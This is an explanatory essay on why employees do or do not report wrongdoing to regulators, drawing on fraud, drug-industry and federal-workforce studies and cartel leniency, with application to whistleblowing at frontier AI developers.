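# Why insiders do or do not report wrongdoing to regulators, and how reporting channels are designed, with application to AI developers

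## What an insider report is and why regulators depend on it

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger by someone inside an organisation to a person or body that may be able to act on it. Regulators of finance, aviation, nuclear power and health care use such disclosures because their own inspectors see a company from the outside and only part of the time. Many people who notice something wrong at work tell nobody. Researchers in management, economics and law have long studied why some people speak and others stay silent, and how governments and companies can build reporting arrangements that people will use. The same questions now arise at the companies that train the most capable AI models.

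In January 2018 David Lochridge was director of marine operations at OceanGate, a Washington state company developing a submersible, Titan, to dive to the wreck of the Titanic. He had raised concerns inside the company about the carbon-fibre hull. Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* quotes a transcript of a meeting on 19 January at which the chief executive, Stockton Rush, told him that "there has to be some confidence in senior management". OceanGate dismissed him. In February he complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety, that he had lost his job for voicing safety concerns about the plans for developing and testing the first Titan hull. OceanGate sued him, alleging that he had broken a confidentiality agreement. Federal agencies did not process his complaint promptly, and he withdrew it, citing the emotional toll of the legal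 battle. On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded and killed all five people aboard, including Rush. CBS News' *Titan submersible owner OceanGate used "intimidation tactics" to avoid scrutiny before implosion* reports that Coast Guard investigators, in their findings of August 2025, called the deaths preventable.

### What counts as a report

Lochridge was an insider, meaning a current or former employee, contractor or other person whose work gives them non-public knowledge of an organisation. When he took his concerns to Rush, he made an internal report, which is a disclosure inside the organisation, whether to a manager, compliance team, hotline or the board. His complaint to OSHA was an external report, which is a disclosure to a regulator, law-enforcement body or legislature. Going to a newspaper in 2018 would have been a public disclosure. The document library of the U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan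 Submersible Marine Board of Investigation* holds both the transcript of his meeting with Rush and OSHA's case file.

In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), the management scholars Near and Miceli define whistleblowing as the disclosure, by current or former members of an organisation, of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or organisations that may be able to act. *The Sound of Silence*, a review on the website of Canada's public-sector integrity commissioner, describes this as perhaps the most frequently used definition. It has four elements: the whistleblower, the act of complaint, the party that receives the complaint, and the organisation the complaint is against.

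Under Near and Miceli's definition, a whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice being reported, so a chief executive who cancels a dangerous project does not count. An internal auditor whose duties include reporting misconduct does count, as does someone who reports anonymously. The definition excludes an employee who merely suggests improvements to a legitimate practice. The organisation can be of any size, public or private. In 1985, writers disagreed about who had to receive the report. Several held that only a complaint to an outsider was whistleblowing, but Near and Miceli also counted internal complaints because both kinds challenge the organisation's authority. Later evidence suggests they were right to treat the two as stages of one process. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists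 of notable whistleblowers. Half of these people made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and the share rose to over 80 per cent for their last report.

One part of the 1985 definition fits safety badly, because it requires a practice to be illegitimate and a dangerous practice may be lawful. The Coast Guard found that OceanGate exploited regulatory confusion to operate Titan outside the established protocols for deep-sea vessels. Similarly, an AI developer that releases a model without following its own safety policy may break no law, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. A usable definition therefore has to include danger as well as wrongdoing.

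Four other kinds of communication resemble an insider report. A grievance concerns the employee's own treatment, such as pay, a bad appraisal or a dismissal. People often mix grievances with reports. Lochridge's filing, for example, was formally a claim about his dismissal, but it contained the warning about the hull. An office that reads such a document only as an employment dispute may miss the hazard. A leak is any unauthorised release of confidential information, whatever its content. An engineer who sends a journalist a product's launch date has leaked information without reporting a problem. A public disclosure of a danger may well be a leak too. A customer's complaint comes from someone who sees the product but rarely the decisions behind it.

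The fourth is the incident notice, which the company itself files. Regulators in medicine and transport run such reporting systems, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend one for AI. Its designers must decide which events to report, what information to include, who must or may file, and who receives the notice. The notice gives the regulator the company's account of an event the company has recognised as an incident. An insider can report that the notice was wrong, or that managers decided not to file one.

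### Who brought 216 corporate frauds to light

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) carefully measured how much the authorities rely on insiders to expose corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, later published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010, identifies who first exposed each of the large US frauds of 1996 to 2004. The economists started with 2,171 shareholder class actions. They reasoned that lawyers sue after almost any sharp fall in a share price, so the list would miss few important frauds. They kept domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for under $3 million and several special categories, which left 216 cases.

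For each case, the economists read about 800 news articles to identify who had set the scandal in motion. They credit the Enron case to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the media called the Enron whistleblower. To check the dates they had picked, they looked at share prices and found an average fall of about 20 per cent within two days, which suggests that the dates were right. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, seldom announce themselves, so the economists reassigned a case to them if bets against the company had risen abnormally beforehand.

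In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own management or board revealed the problem. The shares below are calculated from the other 152 cases. The last column weights each case by the size of its fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
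| Industry regulators and other government or self-regulatory bodies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Employees exposed the most frauds, more than twice as many as the SEC, which polices these companies. Still, their 17 per cent share is well short of a majority, and it falls to 12 per cent when measured against all 216 cases. The method probably undercounts insiders. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, the case may be counted under "media", a bias that Dyck and colleagues acknowledge. Frauds that an insider stopped early never reached the courts, so they are missing from the data. The cases are also only alleged frauds, since companies nearly always settle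 without admitting anything, and they come from large American firms more than twenty years ago. These limits make the exact percentages less reliable than the ranking.

Employees lead the table even though they have less to gain than some other groups. A short seller can make a fortune from a fraud, whereas most of the employees whose names became public alleged that they had lost their jobs or duties for speaking up. Dyck and colleagues explain that employees learn of a fraud through their ordinary work, often with no extra effort, while a short seller or a securities regulator has to search for it. One employee at Northeast Utilities, for example, discovered management misconduct while trying to maintain operational safety standards. In their statistical model, a type of detector without inside access was about 15 percentage points less likely to be the one who exposed a given fraud. Employees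 also spoke up more often where the law pays informants. The effect of access fades when the model weights cases by size. Dyck and colleagues infer that the work of investigating deters outsiders from pursuing ordinary frauds much more than enormous ones.

Insiders also tend to know early. In 80 per cent of the cases Beri and Baker studied, the wrongdoing was still going on, and at least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made a first report within a year of discovering it. These were famous and mostly successful cases, so the figures make whistleblowing in general look better than it is. But they show that a regulator can learn of a problem from an insider while there is still time to stop it, which seldom happens with a lawsuit or a set of annual accounts.

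### Why the dependence is strong at frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; California law sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations. Much of what a regulator would want to know about such a company arises before any customer sees a product, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, failures during training, and how staff use an unreleased model. Bommasani and colleagues, in a report requested by California's governor, observe that most information about developers' practices comes from what developers deliberately disclose, whether by choice, by industry custom or under a legal duty. They cite a 2024 index in which developers scored on average 47 per cent for openness about risks and 31 per cent for openness about what they did to reduce them. Outsiders can probe a model after its release,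 although companies' terms of service often forbid it, but they have very little evidence before then. In the fraud study, short sellers, analysts and journalists together exposed 41 per cent of the 152 cases, mostly without inside information, and only employees and auditors relied mainly on what they had seen from within. If AI developers leave fewer public traces than listed companies with published accounts, insiders should matter more in AI than they did in fraud. This is an inference from another field, not a count of AI cases, but it is hard to see what would reverse it while outsiders lack regular access.

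California's main statute does not supply that access. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and the results of their risk assessments. They must also report major incidents, and summaries of the risks from internal use, privately to government agencies, and the law protects some whistleblowers. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify any of this, and that enforcement will have to rest on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. ARI was campaigning for stricter federal rules and had a motive to stress the gap, but its list of duties supports the point, since nearly all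 of them require the company only to write something down. The law does hold developers to the commitments they publish, but a state lawyer can enforce one only after learning that the company has departed from it, and the people placed to notice are those who work there. SB 53 requires no outside audit, so auditors, the only other group in the fraud study that worked mainly from inside information, have no assured role.

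### What a reporting channel has to achieve

A reporting channel is the system through which a company or agency receives, assesses and acts on reports, and responds to the people who made them. Beri and Baker divide a whistleblower programme's work into attracting reports and processing them. Near and Miceli describe an observer who must first decide that something is wrong and then whether to report it. Observers are more likely to report if they know enough about the channels, expect to suffer little personally and believe that reporting will work. Together, these accounts give four requirements for a channel: insiders know about it, they dare to use it, the recipient understands the report, and the insider sees a result.

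Insiders may not know that a reporting programme exists. Some earlier whistleblower programmes started slowly, and Beri and Baker suggest poor publicity may have been the reason. An insider also needs to know which of several offices deals with the matter. Even someone who knows the right office may fear retaliation, which is harm done to a person for reporting and ranges from exclusion from projects to dismissal. Lochridge had already lost his job when he went to OSHA, and he then had to defend a lawsuit.

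The biggest problem with his complaint arose at the agency that received it, which deals with workplaces. The complaint was about the strength of a pressure hull, a matter for the Coast Guard. The investigators recommended better communication between the two agencies. They thought proper follow-up might have led OceanGate to comply with the regulations or give up its Titanic expeditions, according to The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable*. That is uncertain, because the complaint concerned the plans for the first hull and the accident came five years later. Still, a recipient who cannot judge a technical warning, or has no power over its subject, needs a quick way to pass it to someone with the expertise and authority to act on it.

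Lochridge told GeekWire, a technology news site, that OSHA "were handed everything" and "let us down". An agency that leaves a complaint unprocessed may also lose later reports. In a US Merit Systems Protection Board survey of federal employees, published in 1981, about 80 per cent of respondents named the prospect of having an effect as one of the two most important reasons to report, and about 40 per cent named protection from retaliation, according to Near and Miceli. Survey answers may not match behaviour, and these civil servants had unusual job security. Still, colleagues watch what happens to a report, and if managers tolerate the wrongdoing and punish whoever complained, the next person to notice something learns not to act.

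## What deters insiders from reporting

Insiders who stay silent about wrongdoing often never decided to. To report it, a person must notice something, judge it to be wrong, feel responsible for acting, choose whom to tell, and tell them. People stop at every step, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a law against retaliation won't lead an engineer to report a bad test result if she has persuaded herself it was a fluke.

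### From noticing to telling

Some of the best detail on these steps comes from the drug industry. For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello traced 42 people behind 17 fraud cases that drug companies had settled with the US government, and interviewed 26 of them. All had sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Twenty-two had worked for the company they accused.

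Of the 22 insiders, 16 became aware of the conduct after starting a new role, ten by joining the company and six through a promotion. Colleagues who had done the same work for years presumably saw the same practices and thought them normal. One interviewee thought that colleagues tolerated the practice because it seemed to them like driving at 60 in a 55-mile-an-hour zone. When insiders raised concerns, superiors assured four of them that the conduct was legal, and dismissed the complaints of 12 and told them to do as instructed.

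Some of the 26 felt responsible partly because of their expertise. Seven said they acted to protect the public, and most of those seven believed their training or experience let them see a danger that others would miss.

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) gives figures for the later steps, from a 2010 survey of more than 40,000 federal employees. About 11 per cent had seen or obtained direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in their agency during the previous year. Of these, 35 per cent did not report it, a third told their immediate supervisor and a fifth told a more senior one. Only 5 per cent went to the agency's inspector general, who investigates misconduct there. About 1 per cent went to the Office of Special Counsel, an outside agency that takes federal employees' disclosures, and fewer than 1 per cent told the news media, so little of what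 employees saw reached an outside body.

Even among the drug-industry whistleblowers, only six of the 26 had set out to file this kind of lawsuit. The others had gone to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or family and friends had urged them to sue. Eighteen of the 22 insiders had first tried to fix the problem inside the company, and one took it from the head of department up to the chief executive. Reporting was a series of decisions, and people often made the next one because the last had failed.

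### A simple model of the decision

Once an insider is weighing up a report, a short formula captures much of the choice. She reports if

p·B + R > q·L + C

Here p is the chance that someone acts on the report, B is the value the insider places on stopping the harm, and R is any reward. The deterrents are q, the chance of retaliation, L, the loss it would bring, and C, the social and emotional strain of reporting, which comes whether or not anyone retaliates. She estimates both chances herself, so an agency that pursues every report but never mentions it will look idle to her.

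In an invented example, an insider would pay $100,000 to see a hazard fixed and $10,000 to avoid the strain of reporting it. Retaliation would cost her $150,000, and there is no reward for reporting. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her report would lead to action and a 40 per cent chance of retaliation.

| Situation (invented figures) | p | q | p·B + R | q·L + C | Does she report? |
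|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 40% | $20,000 | $70,000 | No |
| Chance of retaliation halved | 20% | 20% | $20,000 | $40,000 | No |
| Chance of action tripled | 60% | 40% | $60,000 | $70,000 | No |
| Both changes | 60% | 20% | $60,000 | $40,000 | Yes |

The two reforms are enough only when combined. Evaluating each one separately would have made both look ineffective.

When the harm is graver, a regulator gains more by convincing people that it acts. Raising p, the chance of action, by a percentage point is worth a hundredth of B to an insider, and lowering q, the chance of retaliation, by a point is worth a hundredth of L. For this insider, those are $1,000 and $1,500, so lowering the chance of retaliation does more per point. If she thought people might die and valued stopping the harm at $300,000, a point of p would be worth $3,000. Raising the chance of action from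 20 to 24 per cent would then be enough to make her report, whereas the chance of retaliation would have to fall from 40 to 33 per cent to have the same effect.

When an insider is sure that nobody will act, the left side is zero, and protection will not make her report if reporting would still leave her even slightly worse off. Even the first insider, who faces a 40 per cent chance of retaliation, will report if she is sure that somebody will act.

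The model omits duty, which leads some people to report even when they don't expect to succeed. Adding a term for duty would let the formula fit any behaviour, because nobody can observe the term's size. Loyalty enters only as part of C, as reluctance to turn on colleagues, though a loyal employee may also report to protect the company from the effects of the misconduct. The model also assumes that the conduct is wrong. An insider who thinks there is an even chance that she has misunderstood will count only half of B, and she also risks the embarrassment of a false alarm.

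### What employees say would stop them

In 2010, the Board asked federal employees which considerations would affect their decision to report wrongdoing if they observed it the next day. These are 12 of the 21 considerations it listed.

| Concern | Share saying it would matter to some or a great extent |
|---|---|
| Whether they had sufficient proof | 74% |
| The event might not amount to wrongdoing or a danger | 58% |
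| It might not be serious enough | 58% |
| Nothing would be done to stop it | 54% |
| Harm to relations with co-workers | 41% |
| Nothing could be done to stop it | 41% |
| Retaliation of a kind not on the list | 39% |
| Suspension, demotion or dismissal | 37% |
| Someone else had already reported it | 34% |
| Not knowing whom to tell | 33% |
| Getting someone into trouble | 33% |
| Being seen as disloyal | 32% |

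Doubt is the most common reason for not reporting, followed by a sense of futility. Fear of retaliation is cited less often than either. Answers to a second question followed a similar order. Ninety per cent said it would be important to them that something was done about the activity, 62 per cent that they were protected from reprisal, and 16 per cent that they could receive a cash award. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board concluded that employees care more about whether an agency will act on a report than about any unpleasant consequence for themselves.

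That conclusion relies heavily on what people say about hypothetical cases. A survey question points out the wrongdoing to them, and answering it has no consequences for them. People may also be more willing to tell a researcher that they would worry about proof than that they would be afraid. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people, to test how well intentions can substitute for behaviour as a measure. They found that the factors associated with an intention to report differ from those associated with actual reporting. A reform that raises the number of employees who say they would report may therefore not increase the number of reports.

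It is harder to say how much people's stated intentions differ from what they do. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, observes that many studies warn about hypothetical cases and student samples with little evidence, and that scholars had hardly advanced the question since 2005. Surveys of intentions are still useful because they can include people who stay silent, who are missing from records of actual reports. The Board's ranking is a fair guide to what employees consider, though it poorly reflects how much each worry changes what they do. Federal employees' job security would also lead them to rank retaliation lower.

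### Retaliation

The Board's surveys indicate roughly how often retaliation happens in ordinary cases. In 2010, among federal employees whom others had identified as the source of a report, about 36 per cent said that managers had retaliated against them or threatened to do so within the past year, compared with 37 per cent in 1992. Another 44 per cent in 2010 said that nothing had happened to them, and 7 per cent said that management had given them credit.

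Most of the reported reprisals fell short of dismissal. Of the roughly 400 people who described reprisals or threats in 2010, 64 per cent said colleagues or managers had shunned them, 54 per cent said they had suffered verbal harassment or intimidation, and 50 per cent said they had received a poor appraisal. Nine per cent said they had lost their job, but the survey would have missed most dismissals because it went only to current employees, and so reached dismissed people only if they had returned to government. The figures also reflect respondents' perceptions, and a poor appraisal may follow a report without being a punishment for it.

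Outcomes for insiders look much worse in fraud cases. Dyck and colleagues examined 27 cases in which an employee exposed a corporate fraud. In 37 per cent, the employee hid their identity. Of the 17 employees whose names became known, 14 (82 per cent) lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had to accept significantly altered duties. Many said that they had to move to another industry, and often to another town. The lawyer for James Bingham, a whistleblower at Xerox, said that his client would "never get a job in Corporate America again". In some cases it is unclear whether the report or the dismissal came first. Twenty-nine per cent of the named employees sued for wrongful dismissal, and some of them may have gone public in revenge.

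In the drug-industry interviews, 18 of the 22 insiders told Kesselheim and colleagues that their companies had pressured them. Retaliation can look like ordinary management. One salesperson's territory was redrawn to include more difficult doctors farther away, which made the job hard to do and could have given the company a reason for dismissal. Four insiders described inducements, including a promotion offered in return for silence. Five lost their jobs, and five said that the company had blocked them from getting work elsewhere. At least eight described the financial consequences as devastating.

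The cases took 4.9 years on average from filing to closure. Thirteen of the interviewees reported stress-related illness, and only two of the 22 insiders were still working in the industry after the settlement. None of the four outsiders, who had sued without working for the company, reported similar problems. Everyone in the sample had won, and their median share after fees and taxes was $3 million, but most still thought the money had not been worth what they had gone through.

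*How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, uses lawsuits, career profiles and public records on up to 1,168 people who had sued under the same law. In more than a third of cases the employee reported being dismissed by the firm, and in only 21 per cent was there no retaliation. However, among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, the average person found a new job within about a year, and for 52 per cent the new job was at least as good as the old one. One, five and ten years after filing, whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3 to 8.6 per cent lower than those of similar people at the same firm. Rank-and-file employees bore most of the loss.

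Those figures probably make the outcome look slightly better than it was. People whose careers have collapsed may be less likely to keep a profile up to date, and the study estimates each person's income from the median for their neighbourhood, so it misses losses that did not force a move. Even so, a study of this size is a better guide to the usual case than a few famous ones. The usual case is an early shock, a lasting but moderate loss of income, and a fair chance of an equivalent job. An insider who has read only about the famous cases will overestimate L, and may keep quiet for that reason.

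These studies don't prove that fear of retaliation keeps people silent, since everyone in them spoke up. Testing that requires a change in the financial harm from retaliation while the workplace stays the same. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in unemployment benefits as a natural experiment. Higher benefits reduce what an employee loses when fired, and the increases are unrelated to how any one employer treats complaints. After the increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, so the extra complaints had merit.

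The effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation is more likely, judging by their weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring. The model predicts this, because benefits reduce L, and a reduction in L matters only in proportion to q. At a company that never punishes anyone for reporting, better unemployment benefits should not change the number of complaints.

*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, a seminar abstract of this research, estimates that a law that fully prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise complaints by 36.9 per cent. This figure is extrapolated from changes in benefits to a degree of protection that no law is likely to achieve, so it is best treated as an upper limit on what job protection can do for this kind of report. If the estimate is roughly right, employees would still not make most of the complaints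 they now withhold, even if their jobs were perfectly safe, unless the number withheld is quite small.

*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) found that injuries fell substantially in US states that barred employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming injury compensation. Because the rule covered both, the result cannot separate the effect of more reports from the effect of more claims.

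### Futility

Insiders who expect a report to achieve nothing are often right, at least about how their employer will respond. In the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied, employees said that the firm had typically ignored the problem they raised. By their accounts, it had tried to cover the matter up in 10 per cent of the allegations and had opened an internal investigation in only 6 per cent. These accounts come from people who went on to sue, so the sample includes few employers who fixed the problem promptly.

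Employees' confidence in regulators is not much stronger. In a survey of almost 4,000 employees by Sinja Leonelli, an accounting scholar at New York University, about half thought regulators lacked the interest or ability to act against companies. *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) later tested whether a regulator can change such beliefs. It studied OSHA, the agency that had received David Lochridge's complaint about OceanGate. OSHA issued a press release only when the penalty for a safety violation exceeded a set amount, so the researchers could compare places that had similar violations but differed in publicity. They compared employers in the same industry and state, using 554 press releases between 2003 and 2023 and more than a million complaints.

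After a press release, complaints about nearby employers in the industry rose by about 15 per cent. The increase was modest in absolute terms, around 400 extra complaints from all the releases together, and it disappeared after about six months. But the extra complaints led to more inspections and more detected violations, and injury rates fell over the following two years.

The rise came mainly from releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme, and it was stronger where a worker's report had triggered the case. It appeared only when news outlets covered the release. Only complaints about the same kind of hazard increased, which suggests that some workers had recognised their own workplace in the story and learnt that the law was on their side. The 15 per cent rise therefore combines the effects of less futility, less doubt and better knowledge of the channel, which the study cannot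 separate.

It does bear on the comparison between p and q. The increase was concentrated in states with high rates of union membership, where workers have more support against an employer. Publicity about enforcement had little effect where workers had less support. Similarly, tripling the invented insider's estimate of the chance of action made no difference while she still feared for her job.

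The 15 per cent figure measures the effect of a single press release, while the 36.9 per cent figure estimates the effect of removing the risk of retaliation completely, so comparing them doesn't show that retaliation is the bigger deterrent. Protecting people from employers takes laws, investigators and years of litigation, while a regulator that already acts on reports can tell the public so at almost no cost, although the six-month limit means it has to keep doing so.

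### Loyalty and social cost

Besides retaliation from their employer, insiders who report can face disapproval and exclusion from colleagues, who often act without being asked to. Of the federal employees who were known to have made a report in 2010, 18 per cent said that it had made their co-workers unhappy with them. Only 22 per cent of all respondents expected praise at work for disclosing wrongdoing. One of the drug-industry insiders said that "not one person" spoke to them after the complaint and described being "persona non grata".

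Co-workers may have a stake in the wrongdoing. Eleven of the people Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed had at first refused to take part in the schemes. Insiders among them said their results then lagged behind those of colleagues whose sales the schemes had boosted. In such a workplace, a report threatens co-workers' bonuses as well as the company. The interviewees thought many of their colleagues had families and could not afford to risk a job, and mostly did not see them as bad people.

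Dey and colleagues searched public records for divorces, legal trouble and traffic violations, and found no evidence of meaningful social harm when they compared whistleblowers with similar employees who had not reported. In the interviews, by contrast, six of the 26 insiders described divorce, severe strain on a marriage or other family conflict. Divorce is common enough that it is hard to conclude much from six cases without a comparison group, so lasting damage to family life looks rarer than the interviews imply. Exclusion at work, such as eating lunch alone, is common but hard to count because it does not appear in public records.

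Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that the closer people were to a wrongdoer, the more willing they said they were to report. The result surprised them, since one would expect loyalty to make people shield those they are close to. Closeness may bring better evidence or a stronger sense of betrayal. This finding is about intentions, though, and reporting a friend may be easier to contemplate than to do.

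People who report wrongdoing in AI could lose more than whistleblowers usually do. Beri and Baker argue that the industry is small and tight-knit, that the same people meet at work and at weekends, and that staff may have unusually lucrative careers to lose. The claim about social life is a reasonable guess, based largely on one writer's description of San Francisco.

### Doubt, and not knowing where to go

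The top concern on the Board's list, insufficient proof, arises partly from a misunderstanding. The law protects federal whistleblowers whose conclusions were reasonable, even if they turn out to be wrong. Many people evidently set themselves a higher standard. One drug-industry whistleblower advised anyone thinking of following suit to have "200% certainty". The Board recommended that managers tell staff plainly that a reasonable suspicion is enough, and that they explain their reasons when an investigation finds nothing wrong, so that the person who reported will come forward again.

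A person can be certain of the facts and still not know whether they break a rule, which is why OSHA's press releases about particular hazards brought in complaints about those same hazards. Beri and Baker expect this problem to be serious in AI, because an employee may find it hard to tell whether a system under development is dangerous enough to fall under a regulation before anyone has released or used it. They suggest an advice service attached to the regulator, which could tell a worried employee whether she has reasonable cause for a report. This would address doubt before employees decide whether to report, which matters because people who are unsure may never contact an investigator.

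Not knowing where to report is the easiest deterrent to remove, but it persists. In 2010, a third of federal employees said that not knowing whom to tell would affect their decision whether to report. Employees' knowledge of their rights had improved. In 1992, 67 per cent knew little or nothing about what they could do if someone retaliated against them, and 79 per cent said their agency had not informed them of their rights. By 2010, after Congress had made training compulsory, 55 per cent agreed that their agency had informed them and 24 per cent disagreed. The questions differed between the two years, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

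Among employees who said that their agency had taught them their rights, 74 per cent thought the protection against reprisal adequate, compared with 14 per cent of those who said it had not. Part of that gap must come from other differences between agencies that train their employees and those that don't, since the legal protection was largely the same for everyone. Still, employees cannot take account of a right they have never heard of when they estimate q.

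### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

The studies discussed so far cover federal offices, drug companies and workplaces under OSHA. Beri and Baker's 30 cases, which include Lochridge's, range more widely, across 15 industries and from 1978 to 2020. Beri and Baker sampled them from lists on Wikipedia, which they used only for names, and from the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, using interviews, press reports and academic work to fill in 58 items of information. They marked an item as unclear when the sources did not settle it. In a range such as "43 to 83 per cent", the lower figure therefore counts only the cases with a definite yes, and the upper figure counts the unclear cases as yes too.

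| Deterrent the whistleblower faced | Present | Absent | Unclear | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social cost | 14 | 7 | 9 | 47–77% |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 | 40–83% |
| Fear of legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 | 17–60% |
| Concern about harm to the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 | 7–17% |

The top three deterrents are too close to rank. Each was present in about seven out of ten cases with a definite answer. Concern for the organisation rarely appears, which does not fit well with the idea that loyalty to an employer as such keeps people silent. However, those who felt this concern most strongly may never have reported, and so would not be on the lists.

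The fears were well founded, as between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The most common forms were harassment, at 27 to 37 per cent, and unjust dismissal, at 20 to 30 per cent. At least four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43 to 57 per cent, but it had a positive effect for 17 to 30 per cent, as it did for Erin Brockovich, who became a well-known campaigner after exposing a Californian utility.

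The sample is only thirty cases, 73 per cent of them American. The cases are famous, which may explain why only 13 per cent of the whistleblowers sought anonymity. Because the reports eventually succeeded, the table lists deterrents that people overcame, and it cannot show which ones stopped others from reporting. If people who expect reporting to achieve nothing are less likely to report than people who are afraid, the table understates how much futility deters.

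Beri and Baker found that at least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers they studied appeared to have a moral motive. Because whistleblowers have good reason to present themselves this way, Beri and Baker tried to correct for it by comparing several people's accounts and looking at what each person stood to gain. A third or more of the whistleblowers had a grudge, and at most 37 per cent acted from moral motives alone. The drug-industry interviews gave similar results. Of the 26 people interviewed, eleven spoke of their own integrity, seven spoke of justice, and five had feared that they would be blamed themselves. All 26 denied that money had motivated them, but Kesselheim and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect what is respectable to say. Among the named employees in the fraud study, avoiding legal liability seemed relevant in 35 per cent of cases.

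Even with a generous discount, the formula needs some term for duty to account for the number of people who reported at a predictable loss. Twenty-two of the 26 in the drug cases still thought, after the illnesses and lost careers, that what they had done was important. But a moral motive alone does not explain who reports, because a colleague who stays silent may be just as troubled. Beri and Baker collected information on colleagues who knew and said nothing, and used it in judging motives, but left it out of the published data because it was too sparse and imprecise.

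## Rewards for informants and leniency for participants

Some colleagues who stay silent about wrongdoing only witnessed it, while others took part. Governments can offer each group a reason to come forward. A witness may get a reward, usually a share of what the wrongdoer has to pay. A participant may get leniency, meaning reduced or waived punishment. The reward is R in the formula p·B + R > q·L + C. A participant who reports also has to confess, and leniency addresses this cost. The formula leaves it out because it describes an innocent insider.

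### How leniency divides a cartel

A cartel is a secret agreement between competitors, usually to keep prices high. All its members profit and its customers rarely know it exists, so the best witnesses are the offenders. In 1993 the US Department of Justice (DOJ) revised a leniency programme that had achieved little, promising not to prosecute the first company to confess, even if an investigation had already begun. *25 Years of Leniency Programs* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2019) counts 53 jurisdictions that have since adopted such a programme.

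*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2009) describes a laboratory experiment whose rules show how leniency works. Two firms have agreed on prices, for which the fine is 200 points each. If neither confesses, the authority has a 10 per cent chance of finding out, so each firm's expected fine is 20 points. If only one confesses, it pays nothing and the other pays the full fine. If both confess, each pays half the fine.

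| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A expects to pay 20, B expects to pay 20 | A pays 200, B pays 0 |
| **A confesses** | A pays 0, B pays 200 | A pays 100, B pays 100 |

Confessing lowers A's expected fine from 20 to nothing if B keeps quiet, and from 200 to 100 if B confesses. The same is true for B. If the firms cared only about fines, both would confess and pay 100 each, although each would expect to pay only 20 if both kept quiet.

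The two firms stay in the cartel because it is profitable. In the experiment's market, a firm earns 100 points a period when the two compete and 180 when both charge the best cartel price. Suppose A expects one more period of cartel profits, worth an extra 80 points, if both stay silent. If A is certain that B will stay silent, silence is worth 60 points more to A than confessing, which is the extra 80 minus an expected fine of 20. But if B confesses, the extra profit disappears and silence leaves A 100 points worse off than confessing would have. A should therefore confess if it thinks there is more than a 37.5 per cent chance that B will. B faces the same choice, so distrust alone can break up a cartel that both firms would like to keep.

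A more profitable cartel can survive more distrust between its members. With 400 points of extra profit still to come, A would confess only if it thought B was more than 79 per cent likely to confess. If the chance of discovery without a confession were 50 per cent instead of 10, A's expected fine for staying silent would be 100 points, even if B stayed silent too. With only 80 points of extra profit still to come, A would then confess even if it trusted B completely. Leniency therefore works best when offenders already fear that investigators will catch them.

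### What happened to real cartels

Researchers cannot count undiscovered cartels, so they infer the effect of leniency from the cartels that authorities discover. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) examines every cartel case that US prosecutors brought over 20 years. If leniency exposes more existing cartels, discoveries should jump soon after the programme starts. If it also discourages new cartels, discoveries should then fall, because fewer remain to be found. Discoveries did peak after the 1993 reform and then decline. Bigoni and colleagues give Miller's estimates as a 52 per cent fall in cartel formation and a 62 per cent rise in the detection rate.

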